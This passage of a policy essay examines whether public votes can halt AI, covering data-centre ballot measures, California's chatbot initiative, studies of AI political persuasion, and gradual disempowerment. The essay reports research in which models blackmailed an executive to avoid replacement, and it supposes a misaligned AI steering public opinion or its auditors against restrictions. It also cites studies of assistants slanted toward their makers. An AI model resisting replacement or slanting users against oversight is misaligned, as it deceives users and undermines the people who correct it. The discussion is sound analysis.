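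*Go Mobilize* concluded in 2023 that protesters were unlikely to win an AI pause soon, mainly because they lacked allies in government. Europe's GM opponents had such allies in the Green parties that belonged to several governing coalitions. American opponents of AI now have some allies in Congress, including Senator Bernie Sanders, but not a majority for halting data centres or training.

### Were the halts wise?

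Congress was probably right about the supersonic airliner. Concorde burned a lot of fuel, and few people could afford the tickets. The FAA's 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land is harder to defend in its original form. It limited speed, although people had complained about noise, so a company that built a quiet supersonic aircraft could not have flown it at full speed across the country.

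The FAA has now proposed replacing the ban with a noise standard. According to the FAA's *The Next Era of Supersonic Flight*, the agency hopes to finish the new rules by mid-2027, with help from NASA test flights that will measure how people react to a quieter "thump". If it does, correcting the ban will have taken more than 50 years.

Europe's resistance to GM crops looks less justified in hindsight. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that the GM foods then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Opponents had other concerns, such as weedkillers and corporate control of seeds, which that finding does not address. But some of the harm fell on people who had no vote in Europe. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a shortage in 2002, citing health concerns and the risk to its exports.

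Whether Austria was right to reject the Zwentendorf nuclear plant is harder to judge. Austria avoided nuclear waste and any chance of an accident at the plant, but it burned coal that the plant could have replaced, and coal smoke also kills people. AI Impacts estimates that the toll of restricting nuclear power has sometimes reached tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year for one country. Austrians have shown little regret, and none of their main parties wants to lift the ban.

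The public can therefore stop a technology for reasons that later look weak, and people seldom organise to demand a benefit they have never had. A mistaken halt to AI could delay medical treatments for years, but mistakenly continuing could be worse if it led to a permanent loss of control, because no later parliament could vote to reverse it. Legislators could reduce the harm from a mistaken halt by stating what evidence would end it, which the 1973 flight ban did not do. For AI, that evidence could come from a reliable test of whether humans can shut a model down.

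## Are ballot measures a faster route?

Austrians kept the Zwentendorf nuclear plant closed by voting on it directly, and many American states and towns let citizens force a similar vote. In 2026, some towns used such votes to block data centres within months. Two proposed statewide measures, on chatbots in California and data centres in Ohio, did not reach the November ballot, but California's legislature then passed much of what the chatbot campaigners wanted.

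### How a citizen initiative works

In a *citizen initiative*, members of the public write a law and collect signatures to put it to a vote. A *referendum*, in the usual American sense, asks voters whether to keep a decision that officials have already made. Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)*, a page in an online encyclopedia of American politics, reports that citizens can propose ordinary laws in 21 states. Twelve of these states send the proposal straight to voters, seven send it first to the legislature, which can pass it without a public vote, and two allow both methods. The US has no national initiative, so citizens cannot make federal law this way.

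In California, a campaign sends the text of its proposed measure to the attorney general, who writes an official title and summary. The campaign then has up to 180 days to collect signatures from registered voters. The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide* lists the current requirement as 546,651 signatures for a statute and 874,641 for a constitutional amendment, which is 5% and 8% of the votes cast in the last election for governor.

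County officials check a random sample of the signatures. If the sample suggests that the number of valid signatures is between 95% and 110% of the number required, they check every signature. They must finish at least 131 days before the election, according to Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California*. The legislature has to hold hearings once a campaign has a quarter of the required signatures, but it cannot amend the proposal or keep it off the ballot. The measure passes if a simple majority of voters approves it.

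Most proposed initiatives in California never reach the ballot. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) counts 2,152 initiatives filed since the state adopted the process in 1911. Only 401 reached the ballot and 35% of those passed, so about one filed proposal in 15 became law. Voters who are unsure about a measure tend to vote no.

Initiatives are also tied to the electoral calendar. Unless the state calls a special election, Californians vote on them only in November of even-numbered years, as often as they elect members of the US House of Representatives. A campaign that missed the 2026 deadline will probably have to wait until November 2028.

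### The California chatbot campaign

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have barred offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He thought the bill was so broad that it could amount to a ban for minors. He signed SB 243 instead, a narrower bill on disclosure and suicide prevention.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had backed the vetoed bill, AB 1064, filed an initiative on October 22. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* describes the initiative as going further than the bill. It would have required independent safety audits and let injured children sue for up to $1 million or three times their actual damages, whichever was greater.

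OpenAI filed a rival initiative on December 5. According to CalMatters, the initiative largely repeated the law Newsom had just signed. If voters had approved both measures, the one with more votes would have taken effect, so a popular but weak measure could have cancelled a stronger one. The office of Senator Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected that OpenAI's version would also require a two-thirds vote in both chambers to add protections.

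The two sponsors merged their proposals in January 2026. The joint version kept the audits, but Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that it removed families' new right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the legislature would ideally pass something similar quickly and save the sponsors the cost of a campaign.

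Other child-safety groups opposed the deal. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained to KQED that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI. He also warned in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that legislators would struggle to amend the law as new dangers appeared, because amendments would need a two-thirds vote.

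The state cleared the joint initiative for signature gathering on February 10, 66 days before the recommended submission date of April 17. To meet that date, the sponsors would have needed about 8,300 valid signatures a day. On February 12, Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, and the AI safety campaigners Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. OpenAI had evidently not ruled out a return, because in March a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) was still asking it to withdraw completely.

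The legislature passed a new chatbot bill, SB 1119, on August 31, and Newsom signed it on September 10. The law limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It also requires companies to determine users' ages and undergo independent audits. Newsom signed 12 other child-protection bills that day, including a temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots (Jocelyn Wiener 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*).

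California therefore had its new law 54 days before voters could have decided on the initiative. The ballot campaign probably helped, since OpenAI moved from copying an existing law to supporting a stricter one. In the company's own statement, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) writes that SB 1119 builds on measures OpenAI had supported, including the joint initiative. But legislators had other reasons to act, since Padilla had already proposed strengthening his law in December and more families had sued. The initiative had also been on hold for six months when the bill passed.

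OpenAI also had a say in the legislature. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI's chief executive tried to reach the governor shortly before the vote, and that legislators narrowed families' right to sue in a late amendment. Nobody has established that the lobbying led to the amendment. Legislators kept the audits, although they had dropped audits of frontier models from SB 53 a year earlier. The reason may be that more voters care about children's safety.

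### Bargaining with an initiative

California's 2018 privacy law is a clearer case of an initiative forcing legislators to act. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent about $3 million on an initiative to give people more control over the data companies held about them. He collected more than enough signatures, then offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, the last day he could do so. Both chambers passed a bill with no votes against, and the governor signed it that day.

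Technology companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the initiative, which would have been much harder to amend. In return, Mactaggart gave up a broad right for consumers to sue. He could bargain with a measure that had qualified for the ballot, whereas the chatbot sponsors stopped before collecting enough signatures to force a vote.

Companies can use initiatives too. In 2019 California passed a law that would have required Uber, Lyft and similar services to treat many of their drivers as employees. The companies wrote Proposition 22 to exempt themselves and spent about $200 million promoting it, roughly ten times as much as their opponents. In November 2020, 59% of voters approved it, and most amendments to it require a seven-eighths vote of the legislature. An AI company could try to exempt itself from a safety law in the same way.

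Money does not guarantee a win, however. In 2010 the electricity company PG&E spent about $46 million on an initiative that would have made it harder for local governments to compete with it. Voters rejected the measure, even though the opposition had almost no money.

### Data centres on the ballot

A local petition needs far fewer signatures. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a proposed $6 billion data centre needed 1,122 signatures to force a vote on rezoning the land, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. They submitted 1,529 in March, and voters rejected all four rezonings in November.

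A petition can delay a project even before the vote. When residents of Mason, Michigan, petitioned against a data-centre ordinance they considered too weak, the city council repealed it. The mayor explained that a vote would have left the ordinance suspended for five months, whereas after a repeal the council could pass another at its next meeting.

Other petitions failed on technical grounds. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petition did not include legal descriptions of the land.

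The first vote of 2026 was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in April. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that 66% of voters supported requiring a public vote before the city creates a tax-financing district worth more than $10 million. Such districts are a common way to subsidise data centres. The city had already approved the data centre that prompted the campaign, so the new rule mainly affects later projects. In June, Monterey Park voted on California's first permanent ban on data centres.

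Opponents of data centres lost only one of the 41 local contests on November 3. In that contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review for large developments. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's breakdown of the other 40.

| What voters decided | Measures | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 | Yes |
| Partial ban, for instance on large data centres only | 12 | Yes |
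| Six-month moratorium, all in Maine | 3 | Yes |
| New rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Yes |
| Refusal of rezoning or another step that would have helped developers | 6 | Yes |
| Opinion against data centres | 9 | No |

Thirty-one of the 40 results were binding. All seven Illinois measures were advisory, so officials can legally ignore them. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists more outright bans in Ohio than Ballotpedia does, probably because some bans have narrow exceptions.

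More than half of the measures began as citizen petitions, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), so many of the votes took place in atypical towns where opponents were already organised. But Mahoney reports that 77% of voters in these contests opposed data centre development, and that voters rejected every measure that would have helped or endorsed it.

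A statewide ban proved harder to put on the ballot. An Ohio group proposed a constitutional amendment to ban building data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The attorney general cleared it on March 26, which left the group 97 days to collect 413,487 valid signatures, or about 4,300 a day. The 41 measures in November were all local, and the amendment was not among them. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so many Ohioans might have supported the amendment.

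### Are people voting against AI or against a building?

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026, while views of AI changed little. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* compares a survey from February and March with one from June and July. The share opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to harm the country was 39% in the summer, barely changed from the earlier survey, and the share saying government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

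Opposition also varied little with AI use. In the summer survey, 60% of frequent users opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month, even though frequent users were much less worried about AI's effect on the country. This suggests that many people object to the data centre itself, whatever they think of AI.

Seb Wride of Public First, a research firm that shares its name with the super PAC network, disagrees. In a poll for the technology think tank ITIF, he attributes the opposition to growing concern about AI in general, saying that data centres give people something concrete to oppose. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) offers some support, reporting that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre. The others are presumably reacting to news coverage, their electricity bills or AI itself. But if general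 concern about AI were driving the increase, the Annenberg surveys should have found that concern rising too.

Other polls found even more opposition, partly because the questions were asked differently. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed a local data centre. In a May Gallup poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 7 in 10 were opposed and 27% were in favour, leaving almost nobody in the middle.

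### Does construction stop or move?

A binding ban stops construction only in the town that passes it, so the developer can still apply in the next county. When Monterey Park voted on its ban, a new data centre was nearly complete in Vernon, a few miles away. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) counted more than 530 counties and towns with restrictions or bans by August. That is only about 1.4% of the roughly 39,000 US counties, cities, towns and townships.

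The percentage understates the difficulty for developers, because most of those places could not host a large AI data centre. Such a centre needs land, a strong grid connection and often a lot of water, and opponents organise where companies want to build. Every refusal also causes delay, and a developer who loses a site after a year of planning may have to join the queue for a grid connection somewhere else.

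Ballotpedia counted measures, so its total does not show how much planned capacity the votes affect. Some bans may cover towns where nobody intended to build, while others ruled out actual projects, such as the one in Wilmington. Partial bans may restrict AI almost as much as full ones. Several Ohio towns set their limit at 25 megawatts, and companies are planning AI sites that would use a gigawatt, 40 times as much.

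Governors have probably affected more capacity than these local votes have. Texas became the second state, after New York, to pause permits for large data centres, as Desjardins and Anderson reported for PBS News in August 2026. Goldman Sachs estimated that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned US expansion, and that estimate covers far more than 40 towns. Neither New York nor Texas lets citizens propose state laws by petition, so the pressure on their governors came through polls, protests and the coming election. A governor can also end a pause much more easily than a town can repeal a ban that its voters approved.

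If enough states refused data centres, companies could build more abroad. That would slow them down, since other countries also have crowded grids and local opposition. It would also put some computing power beyond the reach of American voters and inspectors.

### Who can overrule the voters?

State legislatures can usually override a local ban, because towns get their powers from the state. In November 2014, 59% of voters in Denton, Texas, backed a ban on fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. Six months later the state passed a law that took most control over drilling away from cities, and Denton repealed its ban. A state that wants data centres could override local bans on them in the same way, although its politicians would be taking a greater risk after the 2026 elections.

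Congress could limit local control too. A 1996 federal law bars towns from rejecting a mobile phone mast because of its radio emissions if the mast meets federal standards. Congress could write a similar rule for data centres, or the federal government could offer more of its own land, where local zoning has less force. Trump's order against state AI laws proposed leaving state rules on data centres in place, but he could change his position.

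A statewide initiative has more legal protection than a town's ban because the state legislature often cannot simply repeal it. But federal preemption would override it like any other state law.

### What a vote on land cannot decide

Local bans may buy time by slowing the growth of computing power, but they do not require anyone to test a model, report an incident or keep a way to shut a system down. Companies short of computing power would also decide themselves what to cut, and they might raise prices for ordinary users while they keep training more capable models.

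Local officials can attach conditions to a permit, but most of them know far more about noise and water than about AI safety, and a company that disliked the conditions could build elsewhere.

A statewide initiative could regulate models directly. In December 2025 a Californian, Alexander Oldham, filed one that would have created an AI Safety Commission. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes a body that could license AI capabilities, refuse to let companies expand them, and audit companies' plans, which would have had to include ways for humans to monitor AI and shut it down. The initiative did not reach the ballot. But because many leading developers are based in California, such a law could affect much more of the industry than any local ban.

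Supporters of an AI ballot measure would need money for signatures and advertising, and opponents could exploit voters' tendency to reject measures they do not understand. The text is also fixed before people sign the petition. MultiState points out that chatbot rules drafted in 2025 would not have become law until 2027, by which time the technology might have changed.

California's second privacy law shows one way around this. Voters passed it in 2020 as Proposition 24, another initiative from Mactaggart. It created an agency that can update the rules, and it lets the legislature amend the law by a simple majority if the change furthers the law's purpose. An AI initiative could use the same design, so that adding new safety tests would not require another statewide vote.

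Swiss citizens can force a national vote, which Americans cannot. They can propose an amendment to the federal constitution, called an initiative, by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. To pass, it needs a majority of both voters and cantons (the Swiss equivalent of states). They can also challenge a law that parliament has just passed by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. The challenge is quick, but an initiative usually takes several years because the government and parliament have time to respond before the vote. In 2005 the Swiss used an initiative to impose a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has extended several times since.

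## Could AI persuasion weaken opposition to AI?

AI chatbots can change people's political opinions in a few minutes of conversation, but nobody has shown that they have weakened opposition to AI. Few voters are likely to seek out a campaign's chatbot. The assistants people already use could have more influence if they consistently favoured one side.

### Conversations before elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans rated the candidates, exchanged messages for about six minutes with a chatbot randomly assigned to promote one candidate, and then rated the candidates again. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot promoting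 Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one promoting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

The larger of these shifts was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But people mostly felt warmer towards the other candidate and seldom changed how they planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

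In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The researchers also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that effects there reached double digits. About a third of the effect in the US presidential experiment remained a month later. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump, but not about psychedelics. Opinions on testing frontier models are likely to be just as unsettled, so a chatbot might change them more easily than opinions on Trump.

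Personal information may help a chatbot persuade, but probably not much. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 knew facts such as its opponent's age and party, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 81% higher than in a debate between two people. Without those facts, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers measured opinions only immediately before and after each debate. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

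### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 19 models on 707 political issues. They collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

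| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect on agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

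The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change the person's mind most, then used it to pick replies. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, and rules that covered only the largest developers would not apply to it.

The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims and were less accurate than the others. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining every persuasive feature would shift people's views by about 16 points, or 26 points among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors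 seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. Even if fact-checkers removed every false claim, the true ones that remained could still be a one-sided selection.

Chatbots now persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, who averaged 54 words a reply compared with the AI's usual 294.

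AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of the increase came from people who already supported the cause. Since large majorities want AI rules, campaigners for those rules may have more people to mobilise than the industry does.

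### Persuasion about AI policy

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a chatbot can talk people out of supporting AI regulation. The nearest evidence on regulation comes from a study of framing rather than conversation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages that presented AI's environmental effects as good or bad. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI-enabled technology.

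In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, asked 746 participants to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. In one round, each participant discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion on their behalf. Participants changed their preferences in both rounds, but more when they joined the discussion themselves. The agents did not all argue for one side, so we can't tell from this study whether AI would make people want weaker rules.

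The same team ran nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people. Agents had more influence on the final budget when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. If governments used such a system to consult the public, a company that knew how to instruct its agents could get more than its fair share of influence.

### Why laboratory effects shrink in campaigns

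Researchers pay people to take part in these experiments, whereas campaigns have to compete for voters' attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) took this into account in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos and advertisements. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary methods. But a campaign can easily buy more advertising, and it has no comparable way to get millions of people to talk to its chatbot. The estimates used early 2025 models, and newer ones may be more persuasive to the people who do talk to them.

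The effects of persuasion also fade, and opponents respond. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Much of the voting on AI and data centres in 2026 was in such contests, so persuasion could matter more there than in a presidential race.

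The share of voters a chatbot reaches matters as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose a conversation moves people 4 points on a 100-point scale and a third of that shift lasts. If 5% of voters have the conversation, average opinion moves by about 0.07 points in the long run (4 × 0.05 × ⅓). If half the electorate uses assistants that have the same effect, it moves by about 0.7 points.

| Who is persuaded | Initial shift | Share of voters | Share that lasts | Change in the average |
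|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who talk to a campaign's chatbot | 4 points | 5% | A third | 0.07 points |
| Users of slanted assistants | 4 points | 50% | A third | 0.7 points |
| The same users, if daily use keeps renewing the effect | 4 points | 50% | All | 2 points |
| Users of assistants with a slant a tenth as strong, also renewed | 0.4 points | 50% | All | 0.2 points |

The two middle rows assume that every assistant pushes in the same direction, and as hard as a chatbot instructed to persuade, which is unlikely. The last row may be more realistic, and even its effect is three times that of the campaign's chatbot. None of these shifts would overturn the large majorities that want AI safety rules, but a shift of less than a percentage point could decide a vote as close as Austria's on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant.

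### Paid campaigns and the 2026 midterms

Companies could pay for chatbots that argue against AI rules, but there is no public evidence that they have done so on a large scale. AI super PACs mostly bought conventional advertising, much of which did not mention AI.

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab, citing Poynter (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*, 2026). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never gave. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it.

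Republicans then lost both chambers of Congress. AI-made advertising therefore did not guarantee a win, though the result does not measure its effect, since they might have lost by more without it. AI makes a video cheaper to produce but not to show, and viewers can't ask a video questions. Rivals also had plenty of money to respond, as the Democrats' heavy advertising against data centres showed.

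Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, doubts that AI will significantly shape election results soon and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Deepfakes could contribute to that loss of trust. If voters stop believing videos, they may dismiss a genuine recording of an AI accident, and the accident would then put less pressure on officials.

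### A slant in everyday assistants

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own company's controversies more favourably than other models did. It found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The study used 25 different prompts to ask 21 models from these seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about the companies.

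Finke and Casper measured the slant on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always criticised everyone else. The figure for xAI was 0.15. In one answer, which they chose because it was among the most lopsided, a DeepSeek model was told that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of misusing its data, and replied that this was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more. Most answers would look unremarkable to a user, and the pattern is visible only when thousands of them are compared.

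A company might train a model to protect its reputation, or cause the slant by accident. The researchers also consider whether the model developed the tendency without anybody at the company wanting it. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Assistants may also favour AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models asked for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups usually ranked AI first when they mentioned it. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. People who act on this advice may end up with jobs or savings that depend on AI, and so with a reason to oppose rules that would slow it, but no one has tested whether this happens.

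Some evidence suggests that a biased assistant can influence its users. In 2025 Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington had Americans discuss political questions with biased models, and their opinions and decisions moved towards the model's bias even when it conflicted with their party. But assistants also tend to agree with their users. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants and found that most of those with apparent opinions ended up mirroring a user who kept arguing. Such an assistant would encourage an opponent of data centres as readily as a supporter.

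AI persuasion is probably most dangerous on questions that voters can't judge for themselves, such as whether a model needs outside testing. Many people may now ask an assistant about these instead of listening to experts. If the assistant plays down the risk, they may never start to worry about it, and polls would record this as low concern about AI.

### Fake public comments

Companies and campaigners can also use AI to make officials believe that the public shares the companies' or campaigners' views, without having to persuade any voters.

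People faked public comments before modern chatbots existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them. Many repeated the same text, which made them easier to detect, but AI can write each comment differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, submitted 1,001 computer-written comments on an Idaho healthcare proposal, more than half of all the comments the government received. Volunteers who tried to separate them from real comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials, who removed them.

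Legislators are vulnerable too. In a 2023 study, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by the AI model GPT-3. The legislators replied to the AI's emails only about two percentage points less often than to the students' emails.

Nobody has publicly documented a large campaign of fake comments against AI rules, but the US consultation on open AI models drew so few comments that one person with a chatbot could write as many in an afternoon. Fake comments would probably have the most influence on technical rules, because officials hear from few real voters about them. Ballot petitions are harder to fake because officials check the signatures against lists of registered voters.

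### Attachment to AI companions

People who become attached to an AI companion may oppose rules that would change it or take it away. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT. Users complained, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Those users could lobby legislators against such rules in the same way.

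Experience with chatbots can make people more comfortable with them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had repeatedly used a chatbot found it more acceptable to seek care and friendship from one and to share intimate information with it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (2026), people spent five minutes telling a chatbot or another person about an emotional experience, and support from the chatbot shifted their preferences even when they had not chosen it.

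Neither study asked about regulation. Someone who depends on an AI companion might want stricter rules, for example to stop the company from changing the companion's personality or selling their conversations. Attachment has also led to demands for regulation, since the suicides of young users helped bring about the chatbot laws in New York and California. It is therefore unclear how attached users will vote.

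### Could an AI system campaign for itself?

A misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could try to persuade people not to restrict it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this concern in their study of debaters, and add that such a system might try to influence the people who audit it. They tested neither idea, and there is no known case of an AI system campaigning to the public on its own behalf.

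The closest evidence comes from artificial settings. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. When an executive planned to replace the model, many of the models tried blackmail, threatening to reveal the executive's affair. The scenario involved one invented target and left the model few other options. Changing public opinion, by contrast, would take consistent effort over millions of conversations.

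However, copies of a model would not need to coordinate to shift public opinion. If training gave the model a slight tendency to play down the need for human control, every copy would push its users in that direction. The result would look the same as a slant the company had created on purpose. Voters could then become less willing to restrict AI during a gradual loss of control, when restrictions would be most needed.

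### The case that AI helps voters

The methods that make a chatbot persuasive can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports that a chatbot moved both liberals and conservatives towards moderate positions, and that the effects persisted a month later.

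AI could also make technical policy easier to follow. Few voters will read a bill on frontier models, but many could ask an assistant whether it requires outside audits. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes a similar tool for comparing candidates and warns that models can invent facts and have political biases. With such help, voters might notice when lobbyists remove the strongest part of a bill, which would make quiet politics harder.

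Opposition to AI projects grew in 2026 even as people used AI more. The Annenberg surveys found that opposition to local data centres rose sharply within months and was almost as common among frequent users of AI as among non-users. In the UK, 77% of respondents to *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so many must have felt both. Opposition might have grown even faster without AI's influence, but these surveys make it unlikely that AI has greatly weakened opposition so far.

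### Defences

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell them since August 2, 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults days before the requirement applied. Nearly all of them already knew that the chatbot was an AI, and a persuasive chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one.

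Telling people the chatbot's goal reduced its persuasive effect much more. When participants also saw its instructions, including one to hide that goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points, and they judged the campaign behind it more harshly. Some of the reduction may have come from learning about the concealment, so a campaign that disclosed its aims might lose less of its effect. The EU's rules on political advertising already require advertisers to name their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the same principle to chatbots.

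Labels on written articles have similar limits. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. Those told that ChatGPT had written it thought it slightly less accurate but supported the policy just as much.

A general warning can help people resist AI persuasion even if nobody knows what a particular chatbot has been instructed to promote. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers and others can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present facts selectively. The warning roughly halved the conversation's persuasive effect without significantly reducing people's trust in AI. The warning might become less effective if people saw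 it every day.

Disclosure rules would not reveal a slant that a company had not noticed, so regulators would also need audits. Finke and Casper compared the companies' models from outside, and a regulator could repeat such a test whenever a company released a new model. But comparing companies would not expose a slant that all their assistants shared, such as a tendency to avoid recommending strict AI rules. Auditors could look for a shared slant by asking each assistant about regulating AI and about regulating medicines or aircraft, then checking whether it supported rules for AI only when given stronger evidence of danger.

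## Could economic dependence on AI make votes count for less?

If voters' wages, savings and public services came to depend on AI, they could turn against limits on it without anyone persuading them to. Politicians could also take less notice of voters if governments no longer needed people's work or taxes. In both cases, elections might continue as before but have less effect on AI.

### How people could lose influence gradually

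Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why politicians might stop listening. They describe *gradual disempowerment*, a loss of human influence that comes step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without any single takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
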